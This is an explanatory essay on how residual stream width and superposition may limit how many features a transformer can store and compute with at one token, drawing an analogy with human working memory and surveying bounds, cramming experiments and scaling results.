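# Residual stream width and superposition as a working-memory limit in transformers

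## What are the residual stream, superposition and working memory?

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. They produce text by predicting one token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) at a time. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, where it writes its intermediate results about that token. The designers choose the length of this list before training, and the list does not grow when a task gets harder.

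Human working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, has room for only a few items. The fixed length of the residual stream might similarly limit how many things a model can work with at one token. If it does, the limit might also push training towards compact procedures that many tasks share.

### The path of one token

The last token of the unfinished sentence "The keys that Anna left on the table" is "table". The model first replaces this token with its embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that is learned in training and is the same wherever "table" occurs. The residual stream at that token position starts as this vector.

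The attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers then run in order. Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads that work in parallel. A head at "table" gives a weight to every position up to and including its own, computes a weighted sum of short vectors, one from each position, and writes the result into the stream at "table". One head might copy over, from the position of "keys", the fact that the subject is plural. MLP layers work on one position at a time. They multiply the vector by a matrix, pass each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiply by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. An MLP layer might combine "the subject is plural" with "the clause about Anna has ended" into a push towards a plural verb.

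After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. "Are" and "were" should get some of the highest scores. This example simplifies how the work is divided, since real models spread it over many heads and neurons.

Each layer adds its output to the stream and overwrites nothing. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, write the update as

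xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(Norm(xₗ₋₁))

where xₗ is the residual stream after layer l, Fₗ is an attention or MLP layer, and Norm rescales the vector before the layer reads it. (An attention layer also takes in the vectors at earlier positions, which the formula leaves out.) The vector at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers have written so far.

Networks with additive connections are older than transformers, but the practice of treating this running sum as a channel through which all layers communicate comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They compared the stream's dimensions to "memory" or "bandwidth", because information stays in place until some layer removes it. They expected these dimensions to be in very high demand because one MLP layer typically has four times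 as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, there are therefore a hundred times as many neurons below as the stream has dimensions, and as many again above. They also saw hints that some neurons erase information, with outputs that point almost opposite to the direction they read. These observations suggest that the dimensions are scarce but don't measure the scarcity. The models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed in detail in that paper had at most two layers and no MLPs.

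### How wide the stream is

Width, written d, is the number of dimensions of the residual stream. The seven models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), all with public weights, range in width from 1,600 to 5,376. Meta's Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) have widths of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A larger model is not always wider. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives d = 7,168 for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. As Ellis, Wang and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), most commercial providers do not publish such details, so outsiders can only estimate the width of the strongest closed models.

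Some recent designs make "width" harder to define. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model carries four vectors from layer to layer, 28,672 numbers in all, but each layer receives a single mixture of them that is 7,168 numbers long. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also has a width of 7,168. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes how its layers draw on up to nine stored vectors, including summaries of earlier blocks of layers, instead of the single running sum in a standard transformer.

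Such designs rest on the premise, which *xHC* (2026) states outright, that a single stream limits how much information can pass between layers. The gains so far fit that premise but are modest. When González-Martínez and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, a four-vector design lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 9.48 to 9.25. This result is little help in judging how many contents one layer can use at once, because the input to each layer was no wider than before. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most methods for studying the inside of a model assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to the newer designs.

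### Features, superposition and interference

A feature is a property or concept, such as "plural subject" or "this text is in French", that the model represents as a direction in the residual stream. When several features are present, the vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the vector with the feature's direction, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If all the directions were at right angles to one another, every reading would be exact, and a model could have at most d features, where d is the number of entries in the vector.

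Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly. The smallest interesting case is three features in a plane. A plane has two dimensions, so it has room for only two directions at right angles. Three features, A, B and C, can be drawn as arrows of length 1 pointing from the centre of an equilateral triangle towards its corners. Any two of the arrows are 120 degrees apart, so their dot product is −½. If each feature is either absent or present at strength 1, the readings are as follows.

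| Features present | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| A and B | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The errors in this table are interference, which is error in reading one feature caused by other features active at the same time. When only A is active, the interference does no harm, because a neuron that turns negative numbers into zero (a ReLU) restores the correct answer of 1, 0, 0. When A and B are both active, each reads at half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, leaving the same vector as when no feature is active.

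The dictionary size, m, is the number of different features a model can represent at one time or another. The active load, k, is the number present in one vector at one moment. In the plane, m is three, but only one feature can be active at a time if it is to be represented well. Superposition allows a larger m at the expense of k. This tradeoff is much less severe with thousands of dimensions, because the overlaps between features can be far smaller than in a plane.

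Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks learn such arrangements in training without help. They trained small networks to compress 20 artificial features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When every feature was present all the time, the network gave the five most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in other shapes. Rare features seldom occur together, so the interference between them seldom does damage. A version without the ReLU never represented more than five features.

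Elhage and colleagues trace the idea of superposition to earlier work by Arora and colleagues on words with several meanings. They added a demonstration in networks whose true features they had chosen. They expected superposition to carry over to full-sized models but were much less sure that the shapes would. They also did not settle on one definition of "feature", so any count of features in a real model depends partly on the method used to find them.

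Recovering a feature from a packed vector shows only that the model can store it. To be useful, the feature must also contribute to computing new features. The same paper tested this with the absolute value function. Two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of one input exactly, with one handling positive values and the other negative values, so 40 neurons can serve 20 inputs. When given 100 inputs that were rarely active, the trained networks represented more features than they had neurons. Some neurons served several features, and the outputs were approximate. In one network the paper analyzed, extra neurons mainly suppressed interference caused by others. Networks can therefore compute in superposition, but doing so uses up some of their neurons. The relevant capacity for a comparison with working memory is the number of features a model can compute with, and the number it can store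 is only an upper bound on that.

### Working memory and chunks

Someone who multiplies 17 by 6 in their head uses working memory to hold 60 (10 times 6) while working out 7 times 6. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller observed that people can repeat back about seven items after a single hearing, largely regardless of how much information each item carries. The limit is on the number of chunks, which are groups of items that a person remembers as one unit.

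The string NHSBBCUFODNA shows the effect. It is too long for most people to repeat as twelve separate letters. But a reader who already has NHS, BBC, UFO and DNA in long-term memory can hold it as four chunks and will repeat it easily.

Miller's estimate of seven is probably too high. Nelson Cowan argued in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) that people reach seven by grouping items and silently repeating them, and that they hold only about four chunks when an experiment prevents both. Psychologists still disagree about why the limit exists.

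Chunking makes any count of items in a model harder to interpret. A trained model may have a single feature for something that a person would describe as several facts, so four items in a model might not be the same amount as four items in a person's working memory.

### Three places to keep information

A residual vector is the narrowest store a language model has. It has width d and holds the information available at one token position and one depth.

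The model also saves short vectors, called keys and values, which it computes from the residual stream at each position and layer and which attention heads read at later positions. This record grows with the text, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes models that handle a million tokens. A model uses this record when it quotes a sentence from the middle of a long document. Each head passes what it retrieves through a vector much narrower than the residual stream, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and the result must still enter the current residual vector before an MLP layer can work on it.

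A model can also store information in the text it writes, much as a person keeps notes on paper. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought, and each token they write becomes a new position that later positions can attend to. The token stays exactly as written, but it can carry only a little information. With DeepSeek-V4's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the choice of one token conveys at most 17 bits.

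Confusing these stores leads people to overestimate or underestimate how much a model's residual vectors can hold. A model can recall a phone number from page 300 of a document even if those vectors have little capacity, and it may fail a memory test because its attention heads fetched the wrong information.

### The capacity claim and the pressure claim

The capacity claim is that width and superposition limit how many contents a model can use at one token. Any vector of finite size and precision has some limit, so the claim is interesting only if the limit is low enough to affect what models do and comes from the width. Finding that a model uses few contents at once would not establish this, because the number of attention heads could also impose a limit, or the training text might rarely require more.

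*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic, reports a small set of contents that models can put into words and reason with, "limited in capacity", amid a much larger volume of other processing. This set resembles working memory. However, most of the model's features lie outside the set and occupy the same residual vectors, which suggests that something other than the space in those vectors limits the set's size.

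The pressure claim adds that such a limit leads training to produce compact, reusable procedures, meaning internal computations that take different inputs and serve many tasks. For example, a model might use one routine to compare two quantities, whether they are dates, prices or heights, instead of a separate routine for each.

The pressure claim can fail even if the capacity claim holds. Procedures are stored in the model's weights, while the residual stream holds only the contents they are working on. If only one runs at a time, a hundred specialised routines need not load the stream more than one shared routine does. Training could also respond to a tight limit by dropping rare features or spreading the work over more positions.

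Shared procedures might equally arise for reasons other than scarcity. For example, the Anthropic paper suggests that a common format lets a model write an intermediate result once for many processes to read, which would be just as useful in a very wide stream. To support the pressure claim, an experiment would have to change the limit while keeping the rest of the model as constant as possible, and find that the procedures change too.

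## How many features can one residual vector carry at once?

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates seven meanings of "capacity". Two matter most for a comparison with working memory: the dictionary size m, which is the number of features the model can represent, and the active load k, which is the number it can use at once. m can grow exponentially with the width d, while k grows at best roughly in proportion to d. Just as a person who knows 30,000 words may fail to repeat a list of ten, a model with millions of features might be able to use only a few dozen at one token.

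### How large the dictionary can be

Two directions drawn at random in a space of many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their dot product averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for d = 4,096. The chance that it lies further from zero than some tolerance ε is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). A set of m directions contains about m²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is at most m²·exp(−dε²/2). This falls below one when

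m < exp(dε²/4)

With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 28,000 directions. Because d is in the exponent, doubling the width squares the count, to almost 800 million. Doubling the tolerance to ε = 0.2 at the original width has an even larger effect, giving about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions.

This kind of count is usually named after the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. In 1984, William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved that a linear map can send any m points into a number of dimensions proportional to ln(m)/ε² while changing the distances between them by at most a fraction ε. Applied to m perpendicular vectors, the lemma yields m nearly perpendicular ones in far fewer dimensions. The number of vectors that fit can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, though the constant in the exponent depends on the proof.

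Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tried to estimate how many directions real models can hold. Guha set ε to the mean overlap between all pairs of token embeddings plus two standard deviations, which gives 0.0645 for Llama 2 7B (width 4,096). At that ε, a Johnson-Lindenstrauss formula fitted to random directions allows only 277 directions, although the model has 32,000 tokens. Guha concluded that training packs directions far more tightly than chance does. To find how tightly they can be packed, Guha used a computer to push sets of up to 32,000 directions as far apart as possible and fitted a new formula to the results. The new formula gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B.

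The comparison with the vocabulary is weak evidence for tighter packing. The formula counts directions when no two overlap by more than ε, but a cutoff at two standard deviations leaves a few percent of the token pairs above it, so the 32,000 embeddings don't meet the condition that the 277 directions do. The optimized arrangements are better evidence, but the fitted formula's estimate of 40 million directions is more than a thousand times the largest set Guha tried. A simpler version of the formula that also matches the arrangements closely gives about two billion for the same model.

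Guha also calls the absolute values unreliable and puts more trust in comparisons between models. Across dozens of open models, ε was either below 0.1 or above 0.2, and the embeddings in the models above 0.2 are not close to perpendicular. Among the models below 0.1, wider ones tended to have a smaller ε. If features behave like embeddings, which Guha offers only as a hypothesis, then some of the extra dimensions in wider models go toward reducing overlap instead of fitting in as many directions as possible. But width rises with most other measures of model size, so it may not be the cause.

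The figure of 277 is far below the width of 4,096, but it applies only to random directions at a strict tolerance. Guha's optimized sets included 32,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, with overlaps of only about 0.025 according to the fitted formula. If training can find similar arrangements, the size of the dictionary is unlikely to be the first limit a model reaches. But having many directions available does not mean that a model can use many of them at once. The three arrows in a plane, for example, work well only one at a time.

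### The limit on active features

Suppose a model has m features, each with a random direction of length 1, and k of them are active at strength 1. The residual vector is the sum of those k directions, and a later layer reads each feature by taking the dot product of the residual vector with that feature's direction.

If the feature is active, its own direction contributes exactly 1 to the reading, and the other k − 1 active features contribute their overlaps with it. If the feature is inactive, the reading is the sum of k overlaps. Each overlap has mean zero and variance 1/d. The overlaps are independent, so their variances add, and their sum, the interference, has a variance of about k/d and a standard deviation of about √(k/d). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution of such readings for random directions, which approaches this estimate when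 d is much larger than k.

Now let the layer treat any reading above ½ as "present". For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of exceeding t is at most exp(−t²/2σ²). With t = ½ and σ² = k/d, this becomes exp(−d/8k). Almost all of the m features are inactive, and each has this chance of a false alarm, so the expected number of false alarms is at most m·exp(−d/8k). It stays below one if

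k ≤ d/(8 ln m)

An active feature can also drop below ½ by chance, but only k features are active, so false alarms on inactive features set the limit.

For d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, ln m is 13.8 and the limit is 4,096/110.5, or about 37 features. The interference then has a standard deviation of 0.095, so the threshold is more than five standard deviations away. It has to be that far away because each of the million inactive features could cause an error.

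| Width d | Dictionary size m | Limit on active load k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 | 1 million | 37 |
| 8,192 | 1 million | 74 |
| 4,096 | 1 trillion | 18 |

The number of features a residual vector can carry at once doubles when its width doubles, and halves when the total number of features in the dictionary is squared. Increasing the dictionary from a million features to a trillion would therefore only halve the limit. With a million features, the models described earlier would have limits between 14 (at a width of 1,600) and 148 (at 16,384).

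These numbers come from a rule of thumb. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved a firmer version. Without other noise, every reading is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ)

Setting ε = ½ and δ = 1% in the example lowers the limit from 37 to 26. Vompa also ran simulations with up to 24 active features, up to 4,096 features in all and up to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting. When failures were rare, their frequency was close to what the bell curve predicts.

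Changing what counts as success can raise the limit. Inactive features far outnumber active ones, so the best threshold is higher than ½. With a threshold of about 0.65, the same kind of calculation allows around 62 active features. A layer also doesn't need to read the whole dictionary. If the MLP layer in the example has 16,384 neurons, and each one reads a single feature, the formula should use 16,384 in place of a million, which raises the limit from 37 to 53. And if the model could still work with a false alarm on one inactive feature in twenty, the number of active features could rise to nearly 380, although about 50,000 of the million inactive features would then read as present.

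Errors become more common as the load rises, so 37 is not a hard limit. The point at which errors do damage depends on how many features the next layer reads and how much error it can tolerate. I trust the dependence on d and m much more than the constant 8.

### Which assumptions matter

The calculation assumes that the directions are random, but nothing in training keeps them random. Shi and colleagues describe how features that rarely occur together can point in opposite directions with little interference, which frees room for others. Features that often occur together might need to be kept apart, or might work better with similar directions. Vompa's example is "Christmas" and "December". If their directions are similar, the presence of one makes the other read as more strongly present, which helps in most texts about Christmas but misleads in a text about Christmas in July. A trained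 model may therefore carry more features than the limit for random directions when the combination is familiar, and fewer when it is unusual.

Assuming equal strengths is also unrealistic. In general, the variance of the interference is the sum of the squared strengths divided by d, so one feature at strength 5 adds as much noise as 25 features at strength 1. A feature at strength 0.4 falls below the threshold even without interference. According to Vompa, the strengths of features in language models fall off steeply from the strongest to the weakest. A few dominant features could then produce most of the interference the vector can tolerate, and any count of active features depends on the minimum strength chosen to count as active. The normalization step before each layer rescales the whole vector, but this makes no difference because it changes signal and interference by the same factor.

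Interference grows only as √k because positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel. This cancellation depends on the third assumption, that features are active independently of how their directions overlap. If all k active features overlapped a given direction with the same sign, the interference would grow as k. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is about 0.11. Five such overlaps add up to 0.55, so a guarantee based only on this largest overlap can cover at most four active features.

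Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, bounded the width needed for such a guarantee. They required one linear reader to recover every feature to within a fixed error, for every possible combination of k active features from a dictionary of m. A width of order k²·ln m is enough. When k is small compared with m, a width of order k²·ln(m/k)/ln k is necessary, even if the reading and writing directions differ. The dictionary can still be exponentially large under this stricter standard, but doubling k requires nearly four times the width.

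Vompa argues that networks typically need only the high-probability standard, under which width grows in proportion to k. This seems closer to the truth on average for language models, because ordinary text isn't written to produce the worst combination of features. But the features in a sentence aren't a random draw from the dictionary either, and the rare failures could occur on the very combinations that a difficult problem requires.

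### Reading with more than a dot product

The fourth assumption is that the model reads linearly. Shi and colleagues give a small example in which a nonlinear reader does better. Two features share one dimension, with the first written as +1 and the second as −1. No linear reader can account for more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. A pair of ReLUs, one reading positive values and the other negative values, fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and both ReLUs output zero. Its accuracy therefore approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

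The gain comes from inputs on which the features don't interfere with each other. It largely disappears when a reader must work for every combination of features. In that case, Garg and colleagues showed that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear reader, which makes it much like a single neuron, does not significantly increase the number of features it can handle.

Compressed sensing, a field of signal processing that took its modern form around 2006, offers a more powerful way to read out the features. Of all the combinations of features that add up to exactly this vector, it picks the one whose strengths have the smallest total size. For suitable feature directions, including most random ones, this recovers any k active features out of m exactly when the vector's width d is at least of order k·ln(m/k). The vector can therefore carry on the order of d/ln(m/k) active features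 at once.

That looks much like d/(8 ln m), and the load still grows roughly in proportion to width. But the method offers a stronger guarantee because it succeeds on every combination, whereas a linear reader needs a width that grows nearly as k² to do the same. It also recovers the strengths exactly, with no remaining interference. The formula leaves out a constant, so it does not by itself give a number to compare with 37.

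A related method shows where the improvement comes from. It finds the feature with the strongest reading, subtracts that feature from the vector, and then reads the remainder. Each correct subtraction removes some interference, so weak features become readable once the strong ones are gone. But the reader must work in steps, and one MLP layer reads all its directions in a single pass, so it is close to the linear case. A stack of layers could carry out the steps in turn, and Vompa points to a proof that transformers can implement such an algorithm. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The layers used for subtraction would also be unavailable for other work. Computing new features from packed ones requires width beyond what is needed to read them.

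### Raw bits and crammed text

All of these limits are far below what a residual vector could hold. At 16 bits per number, 4,096 numbers contain 65,536 bits. Specifying which 37 of a million features are active takes only about 594 bits, less than 1% of that. A code that used every bit could specify more than 7,000 active features.

A neural network could make little use of such a code. Vompa observes that a small error in a sum of directions produces a small error in the readings, whereas one wrong bit in a list of indices can turn a feature into an unrelated one. These jumps would also make the code hard to learn by small adjustments during training.

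In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the raw capacity a real model can use. They kept the model's weights fixed and placed one adjustable vector in front of a text, where the embedding of a first token would normally go. They then adjusted the vector, in up to 5,000 steps for each text, until the model reproduced the text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose width is 4,096, one vector was enough for passages of 1,568 tokens from books. They counted a passage as reproduced if the model predicted 99% of its tokens correctly when given the right preceding tokens at each step.

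Part of that figure reflects the model's ability to predict English. For random sequences of words, the maximum was 792 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed. It removed about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words, so the limit seems to depend more on the amount of information than on the length of the text. These amounts are about 7% of the vector's raw bits, and eight times what the list of 37 features would take.

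Width alone does not determine this limit. Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B both have a width of 2,048, but Llama recovered 512 tokens of a book and Pythia 160. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) cut models down to their first few layers and briefly trained each one further to repair the damage. Qwen3-8B could recover 119 tokens with one layer, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. Cramming therefore partly measures how much a stack of layers can unpack.

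The model recovers the text one token at a time. When it produces the 900th token, it already has the previous 899 as ordinary text and needs from the vector only enough information to choose the next one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one vector can hold over a thousand things in working memory, since it doesn't require even two of the encoded words to be available for the same computation. The vector also came from a long search run from outside the model, and nothing suggests that a model's own layers write vectors like it.

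Tarasov and colleagues tested more directly whether crammed text is usable. They first required perfect recovery, because the last 1% of errors tended to fall on the opening tokens and ruined everything after them when the model generated freely. Adding tokens one by one and meeting this standard at each stage, they still crammed an average of 1,438 tokens into a vector with Llama-3.1-8B. They then crammed the opening text of multiple-choice questions into a vector and placed it before the same text, written out in full. Although the model still had the full text, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, fell from 62% to about 41%, where guessing would give 25%. On a version of the MMLU knowledge test in which the model had to write its answers, cramming the prompt reduced accuracy to almost zero. Using a random vector instead had little effect on accuracy.

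Tarasov and colleagues also blocked attention to the crammed vector in selected layers. Blocking it in the first several layers restored the model's normal accuracy on HellaSwag but progressively destroyed its ability to reproduce the text. The influence that lets the model recover the text is therefore hard to separate from the influence that disrupts other tasks. They call this "brittle steering", meaning that the vector pushes the model into reciting a text without giving it the contents in a form it can reason with.

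When Kuratov and colleagues crammed the same text into a vector several times from different starting points, the resulting vectors were often about as far apart as vectors for different texts. Some points on the straight line between two successful vectors for the same text failed to reproduce it. A later layer could hardly learn to read "the text mentions a dog" from vectors scattered in this way, whereas a feature has the same direction whenever it appears. Cramming is good evidence that a vector can store much more than linear readers can extract, but it gives far too high an estimate of how many contents a model can use at one token.

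### How loss falls with width

If interference limits what models do, wider models should predict text better, and by a predictable amount. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using small networks much like the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. They controlled how many features the network kept by changing weight decay, a training setting that normally pulls weights towards zero.

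When networks kept only the most common features, the loss (a measure of error) came from the dropped features, and how it fell with width depended on how common those features were. When networks kept all the features in superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies. As with the load limit, this is because overlaps between directions have a typical size of 1/√d. The loss depends on squared errors, so it shrinks as 1/d. Loss was also roughly proportional to the average number of active features, so it scales roughly as k/d, the variance of the interference in the derivation above.

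For networks with 1,000 features and a width of 63, d/(8 ln m) gives a limit of only 1.1 active features. As the load increased, the loss rose steadily instead of jumping near that limit. The comparison is loose because the networks learned their feature directions and the feature strengths varied, but it supports treating the limit as gradual.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In the matrix that turns the final residual vector into a score for each token, the average squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly as 1/d. They split each model's loss into a part that shrinks with width and a remainder that does not, which includes the unpredictability of language itself. The first part fell as d^(−0.91 ± 0.04). They inferred an exponent of −0.88 for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. At an exponent of −0.91,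 doubling the width removes a little under half of the width-dependent loss.

The agreement with 1/d is striking for such a simple model, but it is indirect evidence for the capacity claim. Wider models in these families are also deeper and have more parameters, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers' processing must also contribute to the loss. Their small networks have no attention or MLP layers and never combine features. In real models, Liu and colleagues treat each token as a feature, so the overlaps they measured concern how a model separates possible next words. A model could predict the next word less accurately because "sofa" interferes slightly with "couch" and still have enough room for the intermediate results of a problem.

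## How much width does computation need?

Computing new features from those in a residual vector takes more width than storing them. Each result is added to the same stream, where it increases the number of active features and interferes with those already there. Reading errors also accumulate. In the earlier example of 37 active features in 4,096 dimensions, each reading had an error of about 0.095, which a threshold could remove. But a neuron that serves many features sums many readings before any threshold is applied. With 100 readings, the error reaches about 0.95, nearly as large as the signal, and any error that passes the threshold becomes input to the next layer.

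### Many ANDs from few neurons

Theorists have mostly studied how much width computation needs by analyzing logical ANDs. "French legal text", for example, is the AND of "French" and "legal text". A single ReLU neuron can compute it by adding the two inputs and subtracting 1, which leaves 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. But computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features this way would take 499,500 neurons.

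*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that far fewer neurons are enough when few features are active. In its construction, each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and outputs the number of active features in that subset minus 1, with a minimum of zero. To read the AND of two features, a later layer averages all the neurons connected to both.

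Suppose there are 16,384 neurons, and each connects to each of 1,000 features with probability 1/32. Any two features then share about 16 neurons. With five features active, the average readings are as follows.

| The two features | Average reading of their AND |
| --- | --- |
| Both active | 1.09 |
| One active | 0.125 |
| Neither active | 0.01 |

The reading is at least 1 when both features are active, so a threshold of 0.9 almost always gives the right answer. Each neuron contributes to many ANDs, and the layer computes about 30 ANDs per neuron. As the number of features m grows, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m.

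This example gives each feature its own input line, which a residual stream cannot do for a million features. If the inputs are in superposition, each neuron reads its features with dot products, and the errors add up. With five active features packed into 4,096 dimensions, a neuron that reads 31 features has a total error of about 0.2. With a million features, each neuron reads about 31,000 of them under the same wiring, and the error is about 6, much larger than the signal of 1.

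Connecting each neuron to fewer features would reduce the noise, but every pair of features must still share some neurons. If the layer has d neurons and the stream has d dimensions, the probability of a connection can't fall much below 1/√d. Each neuron then reads about m/√d of the m features. Each reading has error variance k/d, where k is the active load, so the total variance is about mk/d^(3/2). For fixed k, keeping this below 1 requires a width of order m^(2/3). The paper's abstract gives the same exponent, although a theorem in its main text gives a smaller width, √m.

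Computations with many steps need further protection, because errors could grow exponentially from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each computing layer with an error-correcting layer, so each step takes two layers. The error-correcting layer reads every feature and writes each active one as +1 or −1 on a small random set of neurons. It then rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number, which removes errors smaller than one third. With these layers, a network of width about m^(2/3)·k² can carry out almost any sequence of logical steps on m features, if at most k are active at each step.

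That result is about very large networks. With d = 4,096 and k = 5, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 2,100 features, fewer than the number of dimensions. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so trained models may do better, but it doesn't guarantee any superposition at this size. There is weak evidence that real models correct errors. Hänni and colleagues point to follow-up experiments on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, in which small changes to the internal vectors hardly changed the output.

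A wide enough layer with random, untrained weights provably makes the ANDs of its inputs readable. Being able to read an AND from a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model uses it.

### A limit from counting weights

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved the first lower bound on the size of a network that computes in superposition. The bound applies to a network design that must be able to compute any list of ANDs of feature pairs, with only the weights changing from list to list. Different lists then need different weights, so the weights must contain at least as much information as it takes to specify a list. A million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so specifying one pair takes 39 bits, and specifying a list of a million pairs takes 39 million bits.

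In general, computing m′ ANDs requires on the order of m′·log m′ bits of weights. If a layer has an n × n weight matrix and a fixed number of bits per weight, n must be at least on the order of √(m′·log m′). Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, whereas the number they can store grows exponentially with n. The bound still holds if the network makes some mistakes.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights holds 268 million bits, enough to specify at most 6.9 million ANDs of a million features. An MLP layer with 16,384 neurons has eight times as many weights, which raises the maximum to 55 million. A model with a million features could stay within this limit, but the limit is far below the 10¹⁷ or so directions that the same width could store. The limit depends on the total information in the weights, so adding layers, precision or width raises it. It does not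 restrict how many ANDs a model can use at once, because the proof needs only two active features.

Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to the bound, using on the order of √m′·log m′ neurons. They give each AND its own random set of neurons, which they call an output channel. Both inputs send their signals to this set, where a threshold removes any signal that arrives alone. The network then averages over the set to reduce noise and packs the result for the next step. Features used in many ANDs would send signals to too many channels, so the construction handles them separately.

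For a million ANDs on inputs with at most two active features, the formula gives about 20,000 neurons before constant factors. Allowing v active features multiplies that number by about v·2^v·log m, and v·2^v alone exceeds 10,000 at v = 10. No one has proved that this increase is necessary, but neither this construction nor the one by Hänni and colleagues guarantees that a network of realistic width can compute with dozens of packed features active at once.

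It is also unclear how closely trained networks resemble these designs. Adler and Shavit report that later work found output channels in small networks trained in the ordinary way. But the constructions generally rely on sparse weights, whereas *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy network for the same all-pairs AND task. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that a toy network that had seemed to compute in superposition probably does not.

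### Whole circuits in superposition

Computing an AND takes one step, but most useful procedures take several. *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), an online post by Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel, extends the theory to circuits, small networks that can each carry out any task. A large network contains T circuits, and only z are active on any input. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) changes the construction to correct part of the original error calculation, which was wrong for networks with several layers.

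In the corrected version, each circuit is w neurons wide and the large network is d neurons wide. Each circuit neuron is copied onto several neurons of the large network, which also hold copies from other circuits. The large network has no separate residual stream, so d is both the number of neurons per layer and the width of the vector passed between layers.

The largest error takes a roundabout route:

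1. Active circuits leak a little of their signal into inactive circuits that share their neurons. Relative to the signal, this leak has a size of about √(zw/d).
2. In the next layer, the weights of the inactive circuits process the leaked signal. A circuit's weights stay in place when the circuit is inactive.
3. Some of the output lands on neurons that active circuits use. All T circuits contribute to this noise, which has a size of about √(zT)·w/d.
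4. The noise in the active circuits accumulates with every further layer.

ReLUs block most of the leakage from one inactive circuit to another. Without that, the errors would multiply at every layer.

Keeping the average error small requires T to be well below d²/(zw²), and keeping every circuit accurate on every input requires T to be below about d²/(z²w²). Solving for z gives limits on how many circuits can be active together. For circuits 4 neurons wide in a network of width 4,096, the limits are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

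| Circuits in the network | Active at once, average error small | Active at once, every circuit accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 105 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

This tradeoff is much harsher than the one for storage, where squaring the dictionary size only halves the load. Having a hundred times as many circuits reduces the number that can run at once by a factor of 10 to 100.

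*Rotations in Superposition*, a sequel, tested the construction in a network with hand-set weights. The network was 1,000 neurons wide and held 557 circuits, each 4 neurons wide. Each circuit, when active, rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle in every layer. Without superposition, 250 such circuits would fit. The formula allows up to 62,500 when one circuit is active.

Most of the 557 circuits worked for the first two or three rotations. With one circuit active, every circuit beat a trivial guess for two rotations. With three active, at least one failed on the first rotation. When the noise grew large enough to switch on inactive circuits, those circuits added more noise and switched on others, which the post calls a "seizure". At this size, superposition roughly doubled the number of circuits, but only for a few layers.

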